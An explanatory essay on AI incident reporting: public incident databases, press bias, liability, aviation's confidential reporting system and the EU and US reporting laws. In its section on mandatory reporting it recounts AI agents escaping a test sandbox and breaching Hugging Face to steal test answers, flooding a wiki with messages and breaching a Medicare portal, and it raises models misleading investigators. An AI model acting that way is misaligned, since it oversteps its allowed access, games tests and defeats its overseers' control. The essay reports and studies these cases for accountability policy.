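The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents and hazards in news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models discard irrelevant events and sort the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. Another model writes a title and summary for each event from three of the articles about it. The OECD doesn't independently verify the information. The monitor used only news when the overview was written, but the OECD was developing a way for people to submit cases.

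The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,600 entries in mid-September 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Many of the monitor's entries are warnings or forecasts. In one, China's minister of state security warns of foreign spies who use AI, and in another, the head of Anthropic warns that agents could take over the internet.

The DSEWiki case is one test of the quality of the monitor's entries. OpenAI's agents filled the wiki with messages in May and June 2026, and the monitor has at least three entries for it. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* puts the start in May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* puts the takeover in spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gives no year and combines the case with the attack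 on Hugging Face. It also seems to attribute 18,000 messages to DSEWiki alone, though researchers counted that many across six wikis. Anyone who counted entries by year would count this event three times and could put two of the entries in the wrong year.

The monitor's design may explain both problems. If a news story mentioned only "May", the model may have guessed the year. Software then looks for duplicates by comparing summaries, so a wrong year can make one event look like two. The monitor also collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate entries.

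The AI Incident Database has a single entry, Incident 1668, with the correct date of 24 May 2026. A 6 September copy of its *DSEWiki* page includes the entry, so the editors added it within two days of the story breaking. Human editing did much better here, but we can't tell from one case how often either database makes mistakes.

The people running both databases learned of the agents only after the researchers and the press had published. The moderator could have used the AI Incident Database's form in June, but had no reason to if they thought the posts were spam. The editors would also have wanted evidence that an AI system was involved. A database only helps people who recognise a failure but don't know where to report it.

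### A database of flaws

Ines may do better with AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, run by a US non-profit. It collects evidence of flaws in particular models and datasets, not only attacks, with enough detail for others to reproduce them. AVID sorts reports into four types by strength of evidence. An "issue" rests on one or a few examples, an "advisory" on several incidents, and a "measurement" on data and a defined metric. A "detection" is a measurement that passes a critical threshold or a statistical test. The single deletion would be an issue, while her 3 failures in 20 attempts might qualify as a measurement.

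According to Modsys, a testing tool that can send reports to AVID, an editor puts each submitted report into a standard format, checks it and assigns categories, then turns it into a new vulnerability record or merges it with an existing one. After rebuilding the database in 2026, AVID gave priority to individual reports and had not yet published new vulnerability records. Ines could therefore add her evidence, but there might be no shared record linking it to other people's.

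### Cases that journalists don't cover

Relying on the press favours some failures over others. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path into a public database as a series of filters. For example, someone must first recognise the harm as an AI failure, and the information must then reach a person who reports it. Biases at each stage multiply. With four filters, a case with a 90 per cent chance of passing each one gets in about 66 per cent of the time, while a case with a 50 per cent chance does so about 6 per cent of the time.

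A shocking answer from an American chatbot that spreads on social media easily gets into an incident database. The framework contrasts this with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

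Ines's failure is somewhere in between, because it is in English but is technical and undramatic. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect news-based databases to miss many such cases, because journalists prefer stories that are new and emotive or involve serious harm. Atherton grouped the 148 incidents added from May to July and placed only 11 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, compared with 27 under scams and impersonation. Harm that builds up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, may never produce an event that anybody could report.

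The number of recorded incidents also depends on who is looking for them. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, searched the local press for earlier cases, and added a cluster of them. The cluster preserves cases that the international press had largely missed, but it doesn't show that Kosovo has unusually many. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found more incidents linked to OpenAI than to any company that files there except Alphabet. OpenAI's fame and huge number of users could account for much of that.

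Trends in the number of entries are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that entries increase when the public pays more attention to AI, and that individual failures may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. The count could therefore fall even if failures were not becoming less common.

### What press reports can teach

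Richards and colleagues studied all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, along with 4,743 source documents. They agree with earlier critics that news stories rarely contain enough technical detail for developers to avoid the same mistake. They cite an exception, a study of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. The study's author identified 24 sources of risk, but only because public investigators had examined the crash and published their findings.

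Since 2023, editors have tried to fill this gap by recording how the companies responded. Richards and colleagues found 163 documents tagged as responses, attached to just 48 incidents, but 97 per cent of the documents didn't meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded reactions from victims, campaigners or lawmakers, or a quote a journalist had obtained from the company. Only five were statements a company had volunteered, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release. In these statements, the companies promised to learn from the failure but didn't explain what they had learned or would change.

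Ines therefore shouldn't expect a public reply from the maker of her agent, although its staff might read the entry and fix the problem without saying so.

The press reports are better evidence of how society reacts. Richards and colleagues did not find that companies were more likely to answer for a failure when everybody knew who had built and run the system. Incidents in which one organisation did both made up 45 per cent of the database but only 33 per cent of the incidents with tagged responses. Some of the strongest reactions followed deepfakes by unknown people. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents wrote to one another and organised meetings, the police investigated, and lawmakers took up the issue. An entry can therefore be useful even if the developer ignores it, because other people may act on it. The sample of 48 is small, though, and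 contains only cases the press had already chosen to cover.

### Why companies keep their records private

Companies could supply the missing technical detail, since they have the logs and the engineers. McGregor hoped from the start that they would contribute, but eight years later very few do. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) attributes this to liability law. To win damages, an injured person has to show that harm occurred, and an incident record describes harm. Courts can order a company to hand over its internal documents, so an honest account of what went wrong and why could become the plaintiff's best evidence. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were awaiting the result.

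Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without the word "harm". McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could make products safer, but it wouldn't add to the public record.

The liability argument fits what companies publish. Anthropic disclosed its model's stray visa applications, which harmed nobody and so probably left little to sue over. Liability explains less well why companies mostly don't share near misses, since they could do so at low risk. Embarrassment and the work of writing up near misses may matter as much as liability.

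Governments face a related problem, because plaintiffs can use a public list of harms against powerful companies, which have every reason to oppose it. McGregor therefore suggests that governments start with security incidents, in which somebody attacks or exploits an AI system. Companies already share information about software vulnerabilities through the CVE catalogue and generally see this as in their interest. Governments could hire staff and develop procedures for these incidents first, then add other kinds later. This may well be politically easier, but until governments add the other kinds, it leaves out failures like Ines's, which involve no attacker.

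### What pilots get for reporting

McGregor used aviation as the model for the AI Incident Database. Professional investigators produce aviation's public accident records, and a forum has no such investigators. The Aviation Safety Reporting System is a closer comparison because pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it first-hand accounts of mistakes and near misses.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, first tried to collect such accounts itself in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over them, took over the following year, and the FAA pays for the work. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the reports and can phone the sender with questions. They then remove the names and return the identifying slip to the sender, who can use it as proof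 that they reported. Turri and Dzombak call the system a prime example of confidentiality encouraging people to take part.

Reporting also gives pilots limited immunity. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and pilots don't qualify if the FAA has found them in violation in the previous five years.

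Immunity changes the volunteer's dilemma more than a bounty does, because a bounty goes to only one reporter, while immunity protects every pilot who reports, however many others do. If immunity is worth s to each pilot, it reduces the burden of reporting from c to c − s. With b = 10, c = 2 and s = 1, the chance that nobody in a large group reports falls from about 20 per cent to about 10. Once s exceeds 2, every pilot does better to report, whatever the others do.

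The aviation reporting system has received well over a million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. The AI Incident Database adds about 600 incidents a year, although people use AI far more often than they fly aeroplanes.

The aviation reports are still a biased sample because people choose whether to send them. The number of reports about a problem therefore doesn't show how often it happens. Pilots who expect to get caught benefit most from immunity, so the reports probably over-represent errors that a controller could have seen on radar. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in US health care also missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. It recommends combining reports from the public with voluntary schemes for professionals and a legal duty for companies to report.

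### What a forum could copy

An open community could copy the confidentiality fairly easily. Joon could write to an intermediary that removes his name before passing the report on. The intermediary could give him a private receipt code instead of NASA's paper slip, so that he could later prove he had reported. The intermediary's staff could also check that Ines had removed her employer's code from the log before anyone else saw it.

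A university or a non-profit could be the intermediary, but the AI company or a government body that might punish the reporter should not be. Someone has to pay for the intermediary's work, as the FAA pays for NASA's. The AI Incident Database had more than 400,000 users in 2025, but *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget and rising hosting costs. McGregor is looking for sponsors among firms that sell risk and compliance services, and offers them direct input into the database's development. Sponsorship may keep the database running, but its editors would need to prevent sponsors from influencing which incidents it accepts.

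Immunity is the hardest feature to copy because forum members have no licence to lose. The nearest equivalent is an account, so a company could extend its safe harbour to anyone who reports an accidental breach of its terms within ten days. This would help people who depend on their accounts and happen to find a way around a safety rule. It wouldn't help Ines, who broke no rule, or anyone who runs a downloaded model.

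NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, with excerpts from the reports and lessons for other pilots. A forum's moderators could post a monthly list of the failures members reported, showing where each report went and whether anyone replied.

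## Mandatory reporting: what the law requires and whom it misses

Companies have the logs that public databases lack, but most keep them private. A law can fine companies that don't report failures. The EU and California already have such laws, and New York and Illinois will follow in 2027. They apply to companies that build AI systems and to some businesses that use them. None requires Ines, Tomas or a wiki moderator to report anything.

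### When a fine is large enough

Suppose a company discovers a failure that the law requires it to report, and that filing the report costs c. If the failure becomes known, lawsuits and lost customers will cost the company S. If the company stays silent, there is still a chance d that the authorities find out, and then it pays S and a fine F. Reporting costs c + S, while silence costs d × (F + S) on average. The company does better to report if

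d × F > c + (1 − d) × S.

The left side is the expected fine. The right side is the cost of filing plus the liability the report adds. That added liability is less than S because the failure might have become known anyway.

With a fine of $1 million (the maximum in California), c of $20,000 and S of $500,000, the company reports only if it puts the chance of discovery above 35 per cent. Doubling the fine would lower that threshold to 21 per cent. Shielding companies from the $500,000 in liability if they report would lower it to just over 1 per cent. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed a safe harbour of this kind. But people harmed by the failure might then get no compensation. A narrower law could stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but still let them sue.

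The EU's fines are much larger. According to Latham & Watkins, a company that breaks the EU AI Act's reporting rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum fine is always less than 0.2 per cent of the developer's annual revenue.

### A reason not to look

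These duties begin only when the company learns of the failure. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, and a company that doesn't look for incidents may not discover any. In the example, if outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of exposing the failure, not looking costs the company $50,000 on average, while looking and then reporting costs $520,000. A larger fine wouldn't change this, because the fine applies only to companies that knew about the failure.

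Companies have other reasons to look for flaws, since one they don't know about can do more damage later. But Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn of a similar problem. If a duty to report depends on the results of a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company gains by doing it badly or skipping it. California partly deals with this by requiring large developers to publish their procedures for identifying serious incidents. It can fine developers that don't follow those procedures, but the developers write them.

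The same incentive could affect how companies treat witnesses. A user's message may make a company aware of a serious failure, so a company that would rather not know has a reason to make its reporting address hard to find.

### Who must report, as of December 2026

The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) lists the four outcomes that count: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague.

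A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers of the most capable models can comply with the EU AI Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that the Code also counts major cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code's duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

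The American state laws use a different term, "critical safety incident". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, gives four kinds:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage;
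- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that both allow only 72 hours to report.

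| Rule | Who must report | Recipient | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Yes, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread infringements or disrupted infrastructure | Delayed to December 2027 for systems like these |
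| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Businesses that use high-risk systems | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately | Delayed to December 2027 for systems like these |
| California, SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
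| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | DIGIT, a new state agency | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | A state agency | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| US federal practices of October 2026 | Nobody (voluntary) | NIST, NSA and CISA | None binding | Published |

The federal practices cover both control incidents, in which an agent oversteps its operator's limits without being told to, and near misses. Hoefer notes that an event doesn't count as a control incident if its main cause was an attacker directing the agent, for example through text hidden in a web page.

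No general US law requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would make AI companies report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. It had not become law as of mid-September 2026. Older laws cover parts of the problem. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data.

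In October a White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. But at the end of November Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report agents that had broken out of their tests.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to a sandbox without internet access. Arnold and Llerena recount that the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

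The breach injured nobody, so three of California's four categories don't apply. The fourth is hard to judge because the agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means they could find to finish the task. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. It is even less clear that the breach showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

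California officials said the breach fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can settle such questions without the information a report would contain. I find this convincing. A company whose agent had left the sandbox could report the event long before anyone worked out whether the agent had meant to deceive.

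OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta say the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the breach. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

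The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story. Anthropic's case was separate and involved a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. The power to demand answers may matter more than the reporting form, because a first report can be very short. California's form asks only for the date, a brief description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of a model.

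In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Other companies may take the lawsuit as a warning against disclosing their own failures, but silence might not have prevented it, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and might have traced it to OpenAI. In terms of the model, a company has little to lose by reporting when the chance of discovery is high, as it was here.

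### DSEWiki and the Medicare portal

OpenAI had much less reason to expect that anyone would trace the posts on DSEWiki, and it said nothing publicly for ten weeks. Hennis compares the case with the four outcomes in the EU's definition and finds that only harm to property is arguable, and that filling a nearly dormant wiki with agents' messages is far from serious damage. This is one consultant's reading, but the case would probably fall below the threshold.

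The number of posts might not change that. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance for focusing on single failures by single systems. Thousands of harmless edits can swamp a small site even though none would be worth reporting alone.

The Commission looked into DSEWiki, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission had already received an incident report from OpenAI, but it isn't clear whether that report was about the wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the law required OpenAI to file the report. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on the software library RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident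 de sécurité*).

The third event happened in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then did so by e-mailing a general public inbox. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

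A month is about twice as long as California allows and ten times as long as New York and Illinois will allow. These deadlines probably wouldn't have applied, because the breach doesn't seem to have hurt anyone. Still, if a law had named a recipient, OpenAI would at least have known where to send a report. Australia has since proposed requiring companies to report "rogue AI" incidents (cmwlsn, 2026, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*).

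### What OpenAI chose to publish

The day after the DSEWiki story broke, OpenAI said its disclosure practices "need to expand". It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (behaviour that a model's developer did not intend), and promised a framework within weeks. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

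Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met the American threshold. The public has therefore learned more from what OpenAI chose to publish than from the state laws. But outsiders can't tell which cases OpenAI has left out, and its accounts came months after the events.

Voluntary disclosure can put a company at a disadvantage too. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

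OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). One reason may be that a wider reporting duty would make its competitors disclose their failures too.

### California's form for the public

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where both can submit reports confidentially.

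The office "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. From 2027 it must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so a public report that it hasn't reviewed won't appear there. The reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law, so Tomas couldn't search them to find out whether someone had already reported a failure.

A witness would also struggle to show that an incident qualifies. Ines's deletion clearly doesn't. The DSEWiki moderator would have needed answers to three questions, and only OpenAI could have answered them all: which company's agents were posting, whether their model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and whether the posts came from a test designed to produce such behaviour.

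A less prominent part of the law may help Ines more. When a developer releases a new model above the computing threshold, it must publish a way for people to contact it. This requirement isn't limited to critical safety incidents, so she could write to the developer about a deleted folder, but it doesn't oblige the developer to reply.

The law's whistleblower protections mainly cover a developer's employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside firms that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation. These provisions don't protect Joon or the other forum members either.

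Governments could go further and fine witnesses who stay silent, but this would achieve very little on a forum. In the volunteer's dilemma with b = 10 and c = 2, a large group stays silent about 20 per cent of the time. If every observer were sure to be fined 10 points whenever nobody reported, this share would fall to 10 per cent. If the authorities could identify only one observer in a hundred, it would fall only to 19.8 per cent. The fine would also give people a reason not to open the thread.

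### Reporting laws for software

The EU already has a broader reporting law for software. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents affecting their products from 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A single online platform passes the reports to national security teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

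The duty excludes vulnerabilities that nobody is known to be exploiting. In a 2023 open letter, security specialists warned that even the narrower duty would give governments details of unfixed flaws, which spies could misuse or attackers could steal. The law is too new for anyone to know whether they were right. It could apply to a coding agent sold as a desktop program, but it probably would not cover Ines's deletion, which involved no attacker.

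The law places lighter reporting duties on open-source projects. Volunteers who contribute code to a project they don't control have no duty to report. Foundations and similar organisations that support open-source software for commercial use, which the law calls stewards, have some reporting duties, depending on how involved they are in development. They can't be fined. Anyone may voluntarily report a vulnerability or a near miss, and doing so creates no further obligations for them. AI laws could easily copy that rule, which would reassure people like Joon that a report won't draw them into a legal process.

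China's rules show how a duty to report can go wrong. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The rules also restrict what people who find vulnerabilities can publish before a fix exists, and forbid them from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

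In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used open-source software, and reported it to the foundation that maintains the software, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The following month China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the government.

Critics worry about what the state does with the reports. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), found that some of the information reaches the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that also hacks. The ministry could therefore exploit a reported flaw before it is fixed. American pilots trusted NASA with reports of their mistakes because it couldn't punish them, and a government that wants candid reports about AI also needs a recipient that people trust.

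### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases would get an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to tell whose agent did something. Governments would test safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would also have to plan how to fix each failure, and regulators would check that they did so and that the rest of the industry learned from it.

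Better identification of agents would help open communities most. If the posts on DSEWiki had carried a reliable sign that they came from OpenAI, the moderator could have recognised an AI failure and known whom to tell. The requirement to preserve data would make it harder for companies to benefit from not looking for failures, because investigators could examine the logs later. Witnesses would have more reason to report a failure if they knew somebody would check whether it had been fixed.

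Wider reporting duties alone wouldn't solve two problems that Matias and Zhang raise. New York's law gives some of the people involved a reason to avoid reporting, so Matias and Zhang want strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also argue that the way developers train some models can reward the models for misleading testers or incident investigators. If so, an investigator would need logs that the model couldn't alter, not just the model's account of its actions.

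### The case against wider duties

The first difficulty is the number of reports. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder 20,000 times a day, and in one of every thousand cases only a backup prevents a serious loss. A duty to report every near miss would produce 20 reports a day, or 7,300 a year, about one flaw. Regulators could avoid this by asking for one report per flaw, with an estimate of how often it occurs. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events and immediate reports only for the most severe.

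Companies might also report events that hardly matter, to protect themselves. Suppose a company's lawyer sees a 5 per cent chance that an event legally counts as an incident, and a 10 per cent chance that the authorities would learn of it. If the fine is $1 million, staying silent costs $5,000 on average. If a short report costs $2,000 and creates no liability, the company is better off sending it. Larger fines and safe harbours discourage silence, but they also encourage this defensive filing.

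Banks have the same incentive when they report suspected money laundering. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) shows that high fines can make banks report so many harmless transactions that the authorities can no longer pick out the important ones. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal year 2023.

AI regulators currently seem to have the opposite problem, because hardly any known event clearly meets the American threshold. They could lower the threshold without inviting long reports by asking for a brief notice first and requesting details only when they want them. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that how to sort incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

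SB 53 covers only people who themselves use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, so the volunteer who fine-tuned Ines's model has no duty under it, even if the original developer does. Lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, though they conceded that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

If lawmakers extended the duties to everyone who modifies or hosts an open-weight model, some volunteers would probably take their models down rather than risk a fine. Copies already downloaded would keep running, with nobody left to receive reports about them. A duty that carries no fines, like the one for open-source stewards, would be less likely to drive volunteers away, but they would report only if it took little effort or they cared about the people using their models.

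## Designated reporters: giving one person the task

A community can make reporting somebody's job without a law, by naming one member to do it. The volunteer's dilemma has several equilibria in which a single person reports, and naming someone selects one of them, which strangers struggle to do by themselves.

Suppose Ines's forum names Tomas as its designated reporter, and the other members then stop reporting. Tomas has to see a failure, recognise it and get a report to someone who can act on it. If he does all this with probability s, the failure goes unreported with probability 1 − s. With c/b = 0.2 and nobody named, a hundred members all stay silent about 20 per cent of the time, so naming Tomas helps only if s is above about 0.80.

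| Arrangement | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|
| Nobody named | 20% |
| Tomas succeeds 90% of the time, others stop reporting | 10% |
| Tomas succeeds 70% of the time, others stop reporting | 30% |
| The same, with a deputy who catches 70% of what Tomas misses | 9% |
| The same deputy, but half of what Tomas misses looks harmless to both | 20% |
| Tomas succeeds 70% of the time, others report as before | 6% |

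If Tomas has a deputy, the two of them can match the crowd even if each succeeds only 56 per cent of the time, provided they miss different failures. They will often miss the same ones if they know the same products and read the same threads. The deputy also needs to know whether Tomas has already reported a failure. If both see nearly every failure but neither knows whether the other has reported it, they face a two-person volunteer's dilemma, and both stay silent 4 per cent of the time.

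In the game, a mediocre reporter does no harm if everyone knows how good he is. If members knew that Tomas caught only half of all failures, some of them would still have reason to report, and the chance that nobody reports a failure would stay at about 20 per cent. But if they believed he caught nine in ten when he really caught half, they would leave all the reporting to him, and half of all failures would go unreported.

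The 80 per cent threshold also depends on what share of failures went unreported before. If it was 90 per cent, Tomas would only have to report more than one in ten to improve on that. He would also get faster with practice, because he has to find each company's address only once.

### Watching a stranger's radio

Asking a particular person works very well over short periods. In 1972 the psychologist Thomas Moriarty had one researcher leave a portable radio on a blanket at Jones Beach, New York, and another pretend to steal it. According to ABC News' *Re-Creating the 'Beach Blanket Experiment'* (2009), people nearby intervened 95 per cent of the time when the owner had asked them to watch the radio, but only 20 per cent of the time when the owner hadn't spoken to them. The lower figure comes from 4 of 20 trials, according to Posner (2020), writing in a student newspaper. With so few trials,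 the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent, which is still far below 95.

Moriarty also reported in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975) that people who had agreed to watch were more likely to notice the theft. Naming a reporter could therefore help with the first of the six steps as well as with feeling responsible. Moriarty's team found that a promise had a similar effect when the thief took a suitcase in New York cafeterias. Austin reported in *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft* (1979) that, in a pretest for a later series of staged thefts, nobody intervened unless they had promised to.

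A promise isn't always necessary, though. Grzyb (2016), in *Why can't we just ask?*, describes an experiment on Polish trains in which a student asked the woman opposite to watch her coat. The woman agreed, then took a banknote from it while the student was away. When there was one other passenger in the compartment, that passenger told the student in 9 of 10 trials, although nobody had asked them to. With three other passengers, the student found out in only 4 of 10. A lone witness in a closed compartment probably feels almost as responsible as someone who has promised to help.

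For a forum, 95 per cent is probably an upper limit on s. Tomas would have to watch for months rather than the few minutes asked of the neighbours on the beach. They also knew what a theft looks like, whereas many AI failures look like spam or a user's mistake.

### When everybody has the duty

A forum could instead tell every member to report. All US states require professionals such as teachers, doctors and police officers to report suspected child abuse, and some extend the duty to every adult. Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017) compared 15 states and territories that had the universal duty with 30 that didn't, using records of 204,414 children reported as victims of physical abuse in 2013. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their rates of reports or confirmed cases.

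The mix of reporters did differ. Relatives, neighbours and other lay people made 20 per cent of reports under the universal duty and 14 per cent elsewhere. After adjusting for the families' circumstances, Ho and colleagues estimated that investigators confirmed about one in eight lay reports where reporting was voluntary, but fewer than one in 15 where it was compulsory. Social services staff made 7 per cent of reports under the universal duty and 12 per cent elsewhere. Some professionals may have assumed that others would report, which would be diffusion of responsibility among people the law had designated. Alternatively, neighbours may have reported families before a social worker met them.

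Data from a single year can't show that the laws caused any of this, and states differ in what they count as a confirmed case. Other studies also give little support to wider duties. *Universal reporting laws and child maltreatment report rates in large U.S. counties* (Palusci and Vandervort, 2014) linked wider duties to higher rates of confirmed neglect but not of other maltreatment. Pennsylvania widened its duty after a sexual abuse scandal at Penn State University. ProPublica's *How Mandatory Reporting Punishes Poor Families* (2023) found that such reforms led to thousands more investigations of suspected sexual abuse but no more confirmed cases. In *Preventing Child Abuse*, the physician and historian Mical Raz describes long waits and unanswered calls on Philadelphia's hotline.

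The evidence is less clear on whether wider duties make reports worse. Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) looked at all kinds of maltreatment in 2019 and found that neither universal duties nor compulsory training was linked overall to the chance that investigators would confirm a report. A forum therefore shouldn't assume that a course would make Tomas much more accurate.

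Every state in these studies already required designated professionals to report, so the comparison shows what happens when everyone else gets the duty too and provides little evidence of what designation achieves by itself. Ho and colleagues note that confirmed cases rose substantially and child deaths fell after states first required professionals to report, although much else changed over those years. On a forum, requiring everyone to report would probably produce more mistaken reports, and it might lead Tomas to assume that others would do the reporting.

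### Security contacts

Many open-source projects name a security contact or a small response team. These people mostly receive reports, whereas Tomas would send them. If Ines's disk-access add-on had such a contact, Tomas would know where to write, and the contact could forward the report to the model's developer if the add-on wasn't at fault.

Many projects still lack a designated contact for reports, and there is little evidence that having one makes a difference. The best evidence is that outsiders sent US federal agencies many valid reports after the government ordered the agencies to accept them.

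### Wikipedia's patrols

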